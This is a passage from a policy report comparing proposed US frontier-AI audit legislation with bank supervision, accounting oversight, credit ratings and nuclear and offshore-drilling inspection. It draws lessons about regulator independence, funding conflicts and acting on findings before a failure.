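S. 2938 is riskier because section 4(c) doesn't specify who imposes the daily fine. If the Energy Department imposed it in-house and demanded immediate payment, a developer would cite *Jarkesy*. The department could reply that refusing to hand over weights is a new statutory offense with no common-law equivalent. *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977) allowed an agency to impose penalties without a jury for violations of new workplace safety duties, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule it.

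The Supreme Court may soon clarify when agencies can use in-house courts to impose fines. Law360's *Up Next At High Court* reports that the Court's November 2026 calendar included a dispute over whether the Labor Department can fine employers this way under its temporary farmworker program. Congress can avoid the uncertainty by copying the FRONTIER Act's procedure.

### Stretching an existing statute

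*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made it harder for an agency to require audits without waiting for Congress. The Commerce Department's fisheries service had made some herring boats pay for outside observers on board, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, although the statute did not expressly say that those boats had to pay. Lower courts had accepted the service's reading under a 40-year-old rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abolished that rule, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the charge was lawful.

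The decision still lets agencies use discretion that Congress has clearly given them. Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act tells Commerce to write minimum requirements for assessments, so courts would probably allow it a good deal of choice about their content. Section 4(k)(4), on registration fees, leaves Commerce much less discretion. If Commerce tried to fund its supervision of IVOs with those fees, it would probably lose in court.

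Agencies may keep more freedom when they interpret their own regulations, because *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) preserved a limited form of deference to those interpretations. According to Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?*, Justice Neil Gorsuch worried in a sentencing case that a similar kind of deference could blow a "pretty big hole" in the Court's recent decisions, though his colleagues seemed less concerned.

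*Loper Bright* would be less useful to Anthropic or another developer challenging an export-control letter like the one Commerce sent in June 2026. The decision rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies act and how courts review them, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from that law's review provisions. A developer would have to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder.

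That exemption doesn't give an agency the power to audit. If an agency fined a company for missing the administration's deadline to hire outside auditors, it would have to show a court which statute imposed that duty.

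## Audit regimes in finance: bank examiners and the overseers of accountants

Those court decisions do not stop Congress from copying an existing audit system, and finance has two. Government employees examine banks, while private firms audit the accounts of public companies and a public body inspects those firms. The Energy Department's testing under S. 2938 would resemble bank examination, while the FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors would work more like accountants.

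### How examiners supervise a bank

Three federal agencies share the work of examining banks: the Federal Reserve; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits; and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks. By law, every insured bank gets a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small and healthy.

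A permanent team of examiners follows each of the largest banks all year, traditionally from desks inside the bank's offices. The Federal Reserve calls this continuous monitoring. The team meets managers on a regular schedule, reads the risk reports they write for their own use, and changes its plans for the next examination if something looks wrong. Examiners also run the same review at several banks at once, which helps them see whether one bank's methods are unusually weak.

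Examiners use the results to rate banks under a system called CAMELS, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. Each component gets a score from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), and so does the bank as a whole. Large holding companies, which own banks, get separate ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls.

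Regulators keep the ratings secret, and the bank may not publish them. A bad score could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, and managers may talk more freely to examiners if their conversations stay confidential. But secrecy can prevent officials from acting on what they know. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised his company. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that senior Fed officials considered removing him from the board after they discussed downgrading the bank, but kept him on to avoid revealing confidential information.

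When examiners find a problem, they can respond with increasing force:

- An observation is advice, which the bank may decline.
- A "matter requiring attention" tells the bank's board to fix a problem within a reasonable time. A "matter requiring immediate attention" is more urgent. Supervisors call both of these findings.
- A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement in which the bank promises repairs. It is an informal enforcement action, and a court will not enforce it.
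- A formal order, such as a cease-and-desist order, is binding, and breaking it can bring daily fines. In the worst cases the FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance.

Banks pay for most of this supervision. The OCC charges fees to the banks it oversees, the FDIC collects insurance premiums, and the Fed bills the largest companies it supervises. The agencies therefore don't need annual funding from Congress, but fees can make a regulator depend on the companies it regulates. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, got between 12 and 15 percent of its revenue from one of them, Washington Mutual. The agency remained lenient until that bank failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished it. An AI regulator funded by fees from five or six developers would depend on each of them even more.

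### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Their deposits tripled the bank's size between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. Most of the deposits exceeded the $250,000 federal insurance limit. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost market value just as customers began to withdraw cash. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning.

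The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct on April 28. Staff who had not supervised the bank wrote it in under seven weeks, with full access to the records and the examiners. In the *Preface* (2023), they warned that they had the benefit of hindsight and that longer study might change some conclusions. They also released confidential letters and ratings, so outsiders can see what the examiners found and when.

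| Date | What examiners found or did | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Said managers reacted to some risks instead of anticipating them | Management stayed "satisfactory", liquidity "strong" |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, including unrealistic stress tests and a weak plan for emergency funding | None |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | None |
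| August 2022 | Told the bank of its first downgrade since at least 2017 | Management and overall rating "less than satisfactory", liquidity "satisfactory" |
| November 2022 | Issued the first formal finding on the bank's interest-rate models | Planned a further downgrade, never completed |
| December 2022 | Warned senior Fed officials in a memo that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession | None |
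| March 2023 | Were still drafting a memorandum of understanding when the bank failed | None |

The group had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar companies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. The examiners had all the access they needed and had put many of the bank's weaknesses in writing, but no rule required them to act on findings the bank had not fixed.

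The examiners also let the bank improve its test results without reducing the risk. From July 2022 a regulation required the bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. By its own calculation, it was about $18 billion short at the end of August. Managers called the gap "operational", and the examiners accepted that explanation. In October managers changed two assumptions in the calculation, which cut the requirement by about $13 billion. The examiners knew of the change and planned to check it in 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded, in the chapter *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, that the shortfall apparently broke the regulation and that examiners should have ordered the bank to raise cash immediately. An AI developer could likewise improve its results without reducing the risk if a safety framework let it choose the assumptions behind its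 own tests.

### Why the Federal Reserve acted late

Part of the delay came from size thresholds. In 2018, after Congress relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks, the Fed raised the threshold for its closest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank therefore entered that program at least three years later than it would have under the old threshold. Fed staff did not want to appear to apply large-bank standards early, so they did not assemble the larger team until the bank had passed the threshold. The hours examiners scheduled for the bank fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, while the bank grew quickly.

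The new team saw serious weaknesses by November 2021 and considered a downgrade. But its predecessors had rated the bank satisfactory only months before, and the bank was still making good profits. Officials in Washington let the team postpone the rating so it could gather more evidence, and the downgrade came nine months later.

Responsibility was also unclear. The San Francisco Fed formally decided the rating, but in practice it sought agreement from staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, who also graded its supervision. They never graded it lower than "effective" between 2019 and 2022. Board staff had looked at the same examination and missed the same problem, and in 2022, the year before the failure, they gave the San Francisco Fed's program for large banks the top grade, "strong".

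Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required this. In 2021 examiners told the bank that an enforcement agreement on its computer systems was coming, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

The reviewers blamed this policy change for some of the delay, but that conclusion is still disputed. Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, commissioned a second review from outside investigators and announced its first results in September 2026. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, the investigators blamed scattered decision-making and a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisory staff, and rejected deregulation as a cause. Bowman said in *Regulatory risk aversion contributed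 to SVB failure* (2026) that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before the collapse.

Neither review came from a neutral party. Michael Barr, who led the first, was appointed by President Biden and was judging policies his predecessor had introduced. Bowman had voted for the 2019 rule that relaxed standards for banks of this size. Before any of the second review was published, Campbell (2026) reported doubts about it in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. However, both reviews reached the conclusion that matters most for an AI regulator, which is that the examiners had found serious problems many months before the failure and did not make the bank fix them in time.

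### Changes to bank supervision in 2025 and 2026

Bowman at the Fed and the other agencies have since told examiners to concentrate on threats to a bank's finances. The change began with a Fed staff memo of October 2025, Aiken and Williams's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*. When the Fed released the memo in November, bank trade groups praised it and Barr criticized it, Sweet (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The Fed also planned to cut its supervision staff by about 30 percent.

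An April 2026 update set higher standards of proof. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) explains that examiners may now issue a finding about a bank's safety only if the problem has done significant financial harm or creates "a significant probability of significant harm". An enforcement action on safety grounds requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm". If a bank reports its own problem and promptly starts a reasonable fix, examiners will normally record only an observation. They are also expected to accept the bank's internal auditors' word that a problem is fixed, unless those auditors are ineffective.

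In February 2026 the Fed began reviewing every outstanding safety finding, and it is closing or downgrading those that don't fit the new approach, according to its *Supervisory Developments*.

The OCC and FDIC turned a similar approach into a binding rule, which took effect on November 2, 2026. Their notice, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), defines an unsafe practice as one that departs from prudent banking and has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or threatens the deposit insurance fund with material loss. Opponents told the agencies that poor policies and procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience, and that examiners could still offer observations about such weaknesses.

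Of Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open supervisory findings, 13 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and only seven concerned liquidity or interest rates, the risks that caused it to fail. One witness criticized this focus in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), calling bank supervision "examination-as-management consulting". The Fed is now developing a numerical test that would count a loss as significant if it left a bank short of capital with its assets valued at market prices. That test would probably have flagged Silicon Valley Bank, whose unrecognized bond losses at the end of 2022 were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity.

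But the urgent findings of May 2022, on the board, risk management and internal audit, were about management and were correct. The bank was profitable at the time, and officials agreed that its safety was not yet in danger, so examiners would have struggled to show a significant probability of significant harm. A higher standard of proof may therefore worsen delays, even though it addresses the problem of distraction.

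*Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that Bowman announced in October 2026 that the Fed would reorganize supervision into five regions, each under one leader, and that it planned to raise the size thresholds for tougher standards again. Putting one person in charge could reduce the search for consensus that slowed the downgrade, but higher thresholds could lead to another late handover.

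### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Since the 1930s, federal law has required American public companies to hire an independent accounting firm, which checks their accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Government examiners have never done this work. Until 2002 the accounting profession largely policed itself, writing its own auditing standards and having big firms review each other's work.

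That arrangement collapsed after Enron, a Texas energy company that had used partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting, and Andersen risked losing both if it challenged Enron's managers. Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as scrutiny from investigators grew. Weeks after the bankruptcy, Deloitte, another big firm, completed its regular review of Andersen and passed it.

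A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients and stopped auditing. WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted to a larger fraud in the summer of 2002, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks.

The act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, which also oversees the auditor's work, although the company still pays. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts.

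The FRONTIER Act contains none of these arrangements for IVOs. Requiring a developer's independent directors to hire the IVO would cost little, and the people whose work the IVO assesses would no longer choose it.

### How the accounting board inspects auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC appoints the board's members and, since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, can dismiss them at will. Accounting firms must register with the board before they audit public companies. The board writes auditing standards, which need the SEC's approval. It also inspects firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies.

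PCAOB inspectors visit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and most others once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). They choose a sample of finished audits, read the auditor's working papers and question the staff, but they do not audit the company again. Part I.A of the inspection reports lists the most serious deficiencies, in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. In its 2025 inspection of Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) reviewed 64 audits and reported deficiencies in three. It cautioned that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong.

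The board publishes these results without naming the clients. It keeps criticisms of a firm's internal quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed them by then. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) released such criticisms of two firms. Bank examiners have no comparable deadline. If Silicon Valley Bank's managers had known that the six liquidity findings of November 2021 would become public a year later, they would have had a strong reason to deal with them, although publication could also have started the run sooner. The FRONTIER Act would publish a redacted assessment within 30 days, which would give developers much less time to fix problems privately.

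The share of inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies at the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) has changed sharply:

| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient audits, four largest firms | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, did much worse in 2025, with rates of 34 and 33 percent, according to Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Across all inspected firms, the rate was 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Inspectors also faulted 66 percent of the brokerage audits they chose in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so these figures overstate how often ordinary audits fall short.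 They still show that auditors often sign opinions without enough evidence, even in an established profession with detailed standards and more than 20 years of public inspection.

It is hard to tell whether the drop to 8 percent reflects better audits. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculated that the earlier trend would have led to about 17 percent, and noted that the board did not explain the improvement, though it had done so the year before. The results came from a mostly new board and a changed inspection program, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. But the same program found faults in a third of the audits it inspected at BDO and Grant Thornton, so inspectors were still looking for faults. An outsider can't tell from these rates alone whether audits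 improved or inspections became more lenient, and the same would be true of a falling count of problems at AI developers.

### Pressure on the accounting board since 2025

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision could not stay in that kind of bill, and the board survived. Its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the apparent request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. The board then cut its budget by nine percent and roughly halved its members' pay, according to Canadian Accountant. The fees that public companies and brokerages must pay by law, which fund most of the board's work, fell 18.4 percent to $306 million.

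The board's legal powers are intact, but it has used some of them less. It brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). It finished most of those cases before Williams left. In June 2026 it asked for further comments on weakening or otherwise amending its new standard for firms' quality controls, and in July it appointed a council to help "modernize" inspections.

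A fee established by law protected the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from Congress's annual spending decisions, but not from the SEC, which approves the board's budget each year and chooses its members. An AI regulator funded by its own fees would be similarly exposed to a Commerce secretary who controlled its budget and appointments.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies, mainly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors once paid for these ratings. In the 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, while regulators wrote ratings into their rules, so that many banks and pension funds could buy only highly rated bonds. An issuer therefore needed a good rating and could choose which agency gave it.

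In the early 2000s, banks packaged home loans into complicated securities and asked credit rating agencies to rate them. A bank could show a planned deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating, and an agency that refused a top rating usually lost most of its fee. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated for Congress, Moody's gave its highest rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83 percent of them.

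Payment by the issuer can't be the whole explanation, because issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary company bonds, and those ratings held up much better. Mortgage securities differed in two ways. A few large banks created most of them, so an agency that lost one client could lose a lot of business. The securities were also new, and the agencies had little data on how they would behave if house prices fell nationwide. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, where an IVO would have only a few possible clients and would assess systems with almost no history.

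Oversight of the credit rating agencies was also weak. A 2006 law let the SEC register and inspect them but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. After the financial crisis, Congress required yearly SEC examinations and told the SEC to study a system in which a public board would assign a rating agency to each new security. The SEC finished the study in 2012 and did not adopt the system, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

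In 2010 Congress also tried to make the rating agencies easier to sue by removing their exemption from liability for ratings printed in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies refused to let issuers print their ratings, sales of some new securities stalled, and within days SEC staff waived the rule that required issuers to print them. This supports giving IVOs some protection from lawsuits, but it doesn't show that they need the near-total protection in the FRONTIER Act, since accounting firms have faced lawsuits over bad audits for decades and have stayed in business.

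### What AI auditing would have to build first

When the accounting board began its work, accountants had already spent decades agreeing on how a company should record a sale or a debt and what an auditor should check. This let the board adopt the profession's auditing standards almost whole in 2003 and improve them later. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for assessments of frontier developers, but Commerce would have no comparable body of rules to adopt.

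AI audits also produce a different kind of evidence from financial audits. An auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can ask the bank that holds the money. An AI auditor can show that a model can write a working cyberattack, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because a better prompt or tool might bring it out. Bank examiners can estimate much of a bank's risk in dollars and compare it with the bank's capital. A regulator that had to show a significant probability of significant harm from an AI model would have no agreed way to calculate the probability or the harm.

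Accounting also had a large profession, with examinations, licences and hundreds of thousands of qualified people. Of the 1,444 firms registered with the accounting board in 2025, 581 did audits that the board oversees, according to CAalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026). Even so, Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant firms from five to four. The government has since been reluctant to destroy another, and in 2005 prosecutors settled a tax-fraud case against KPMG instead of putting the firm on trial. Commerce might license only two or three IVOs at first. Revoking one of those licences could leave a very large developer without an auditor, so the bill's main penalty for a careless IVO would be hardest to use in the early years, when auditors were least experienced.

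Some lessons from finance apply even without a mature auditing profession. A law can set a deadline for a developer to fix a serious problem or face a stronger measure. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners never had to set such a deadline. A law can also start close supervision of a fast-growing company before it reaches a threshold, which the FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending limits would not do. Delay would do more harm than it did in banking. The FDIC could close Silicon Valley Bank's branches, protect every depositor and recover its losses from other banks, but no agency could recall a dangerous model's weights once strangers had copied them.

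## Nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling: technical inspection and its failures

Auditing AI systems would be closer to inspecting reactors, aircraft factories and oil rigs than to the work of bank examiners and accountants, who mostly check figures. Both AI auditors and technical inspectors need to understand a design well enough to find a flaw its makers missed. The history of technical inspection also matters for choosing an agency, because two federal regulators that had to promote or profit from the industries they regulated lost so much trust that the government broke them up.

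### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the government's monopoly on nuclear technology. A 1954 law opened the technology to private companies and gave the commission three jobs: to keep making weapons, to encourage a nuclear power industry, and to protect the public from that industry's hazards. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, called these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The United States hurried to build reactors less because it needed electricity than because it feared Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby described unnecessary regulation as the great hazard facing the technology.

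The conflict appeared within two years. In January 1956, a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's outside safety advisers said they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission granted the construction permit anyway. The plant, Fermi 1, partially melted down in 1966 but released no significant radiation outside the plant.

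Utilities ordered four nuclear plants in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the commission's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent and its regulatory staff by about 50 percent, according to an official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over this work. Companies were designing plants of up to 1,100 megawatts based on experience with reactors of 200 megawatts or less. In a plant that large, a melting core might break through the containment building, which regulators had treated as the last line of defense. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale. The commission had planned an experimental reactor to study the problem, but it moved some of the money to its breeder reactor program.

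In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the commission's Idaho site heated a nine-inch model of a reactor core, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency coolant. About 90 percent of the emergency coolant flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed so much from a real reactor that the result was weak evidence of how one would behave. But the commission withheld the result from the congressional committee that oversaw its work. At the time, the commission's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. The commission then rushed out interim rules to avoid a public argument that might slow reactor orders, but the argument happened anyway, in hearings that took 135 days.

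By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate its regulation from its promotion, according to the NRC's *Our History*. Critics wanted a regulator that did not also promote the industry. Nixon, facing an energy crisis after the Arab oil embargo, wanted an agency that would focus on licensing plants and do it faster. Congress gave regulation to the NRC and gave research and promotion to a second new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). S. 2938 would therefore put AI testing under the department that inherited the promotional role.

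### The same conflict in the Energy and Commerce Departments

Both departments now promote AI. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, the Energy Department is building AI systems for science and has signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Commerce runs a program to help American companies export AI systems. The conflict extends to CAISI, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told in 2025 to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation as well as to test their models.

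If the Department of Energy's evaluators found a serious flaw in a model that the department's laboratories relied on, publishing the result could delay a presidential project, much as the cooling tests threatened the breeder reactor. An Under Secretary at Commerce who received a bad audit would report to the same secretary who was promoting the developer's exports.

Defenders of these departments can point to the expertise the departments already have. The Atomic Energy Commission's record partly supports them, because its own laboratories ran the experiments that exposed the cooling problem, and hardly anyone else could have. A regulator without access to those laboratories might have learned of the danger much later. But Congress got both expertise and independence by giving the NRC its own research office. The office could pay the national laboratories for experiments, while the NRC decided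 what to study, what to publish and what to require of the industry. An AI regulator outside the Energy Department could buy tests from the laboratories in the same way, although Congress would have to deal with the limit on how the weapons laboratories spend their AI money.

### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

According to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, the Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 after a commission found that the existing office could not manage oil and gas royalty collection. The new agency leased offshore sites, collected the government's share of the income, and inspected the rigs. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

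A presidential commission blamed the companies first, but it also criticized the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling," it wrote, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. According to ARCUS's summary of the findings, the agency's funding had also stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling. Commission co-chairman Bob Graham said regulators had been "consistently outmatched", according to KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011). Even without royalties to collect, the agency would still have struggled with so little technical expertise, so the commission asked for better pay for specialists as well as more independence.

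The Interior Department moved royalty collection to its own office in 2010 and separated leasing from safety inspection in 2011. All three offices stayed under the same secretary. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in the safety bureau's investigations and enforcement.

The official inquiry into the disaster also had a conflict of interest, because the reorganized regulator and the Coast Guard wrote the government's September 2011 report. It mainly blamed BP and its contractors. WRI's *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011) criticized the regulator for overlooking its own part. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no role in approving aircraft, so it can criticize an approval without that conflict. None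 of the main AI bills would create a similar body.

### Resident inspectors, colors and peer reviews

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. It expanded the program after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open, operators misread the signs and cut the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together, so the NRC also set up an office to study operating data from the whole industry.

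Since 2000 the agency has used a system called the Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced ratings that many people considered subjective. It combines what inspectors find with figures that plants report, such as unplanned shutdowns, and gives each result a color. For many reactor faults, the color depends on how much the fault raised the chance of damage to the core:

| Color | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | Usual response |
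|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The company fixes the fault, and normal inspections continue |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Extra inspection of the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Broader inspection by a team |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | Wide review of the plant and its management, with orders if needed |

Suppose a broken backup pump raises the chance of core damage by 1 in 20,000 a year, and the pump stays broken for a tenth of a year. The added risk is 1 in 200,000, so the NRC rates the finding white. The NRC gives several white findings in the same area the same attention as one yellow finding. It can also keep a plant shut if the plant's performance becomes unacceptable.

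The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of its own staff and experienced people from other plants to each site about every two years. It keeps its ratings confidential, but chief executives hear about each other's results, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings. Utilities have a strong reason to be frank, because an accident at one plant could close the others, and they rarely compete for the same customers. AI developers have the same reason to be frank, but they compete directly, so OpenAI would hesitate to let Google's engineers study its security.

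The Deepwater Horizon commission recommended a similar institute for oil drilling, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. The commission doubted that the American Petroleum Institute could set reliable safety standards while serving as the industry's main lobbyist. The oil industry opened the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute in 2011.

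### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel. The stainless steel lining that still held back the water was less than a third of an inch thick and had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

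The corrosion had gone on for at least four years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) lists the signs that were available to them:

- Unexplained leakage had been about 0.06 gallons a minute until 1998. After a repair in 1999 it stayed between 0.15 and 0.25, well under the legal limit of 1.
- The air coolers had seldom needed cleaning, but between late 1998 and May 2001 workers had to clean acid deposits off them 28 times.
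- Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times in four years, and their filters also collected rust.
- In 2000 a company official showed one of the inspectors photographs of rust-colored acid on the lid, by the official's account. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO he would not have thought them significant.

The inspectors had access, but they did not know what the signs meant. Specialists elsewhere in the NRC might have known, but the agency had no reliable way to get minor observations to them. Even the regional inspector who oversaw the plant's lid inspection in 2000 had not seen the agency's bulletins on acid corrosion. The region was short of staff and sent its people to plants with worse reputations. Davis-Besse had only green ratings, and since 2000 the new system had kept minor problems out of inspection reports.

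The NRC also hesitated once it suspected a problem. In 2001 it asked plants like Davis-Besse to check for cracked tubes by December 31. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown at the end of March. The agency drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to a date in mid-February. GAO's consultants concluded that the risk estimate behind this compromise was too low, and that even that estimate exceeded the level of risk the agency normally accepted.

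The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of GAO's report was unbalanced, and it rejected two of the five recommendations, including one for written guidance on when to shut a plant. The NRC did require more thorough lid examinations and better training. GAO had left FirstEnergy's conduct to other investigators. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had misled the NRC and agreed to pay $28 million.

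This suggests that federal examiners stationed inside AI companies would need specialists who see reports from every company and can recognize a pattern that looks trivial at any single one. They would also need a rule for acting on a suspicion, set before a company starts to bargain over dates.

### Changes to nuclear inspection since 2025

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its oversight of reactors. The NRC (2026) announced in March that it would cut routine inspection hours by about 38 percent. That would leave about 1,250 of the 2,012 hours a year that the previous program took at a typical site. *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, an article by the industry's trade association, NEI, gives a consistent figure of "over 1200".

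Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. The NRC dropped five of these inspectors' procedures, which had turned up few problems, and moved the most important requirements into other procedures, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Smaller teams will check every three years whether plants find and fix their own problems. In April the NRC (2026) voted to roughly halve the effort it spends on security inspections. By 2028 plant operators will lead the mock attacks that test their own guards, while NRC staff observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

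The NRC had evidence to support cutting inspections. In its *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff reported that events that could lead to core damage had fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years, and that emergency shutdowns since 2020 had occurred at about half the rate of the early 2000s. These figures are hard to manipulate, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from the inspections. If inspections kept operators careful, the harm from cutting them might take years to appear. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, found gains in efficiency from the current reforms but warned that further changes could undermine public confidence.

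The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a problem as "more than minor", so inspectors will document fewer findings of very low significance, though companies must still correct those problems. This change is harder to defend after Davis-Besse, where each sign looked minor on its own. A record of small findings would let someone connect such signs. The staff paper notes that the agency received a formal internal objection to its plans for this screening.

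The NRC now includes "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society" in its description of its purpose, and its commissioners have written about moving resources from oversight to licensing. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. Congress separated the regulator from the promoters of nuclear power in 1974, but a president who wants more reactors can still push the NRC toward promotion.

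### How the Energy Department regulates its own sites

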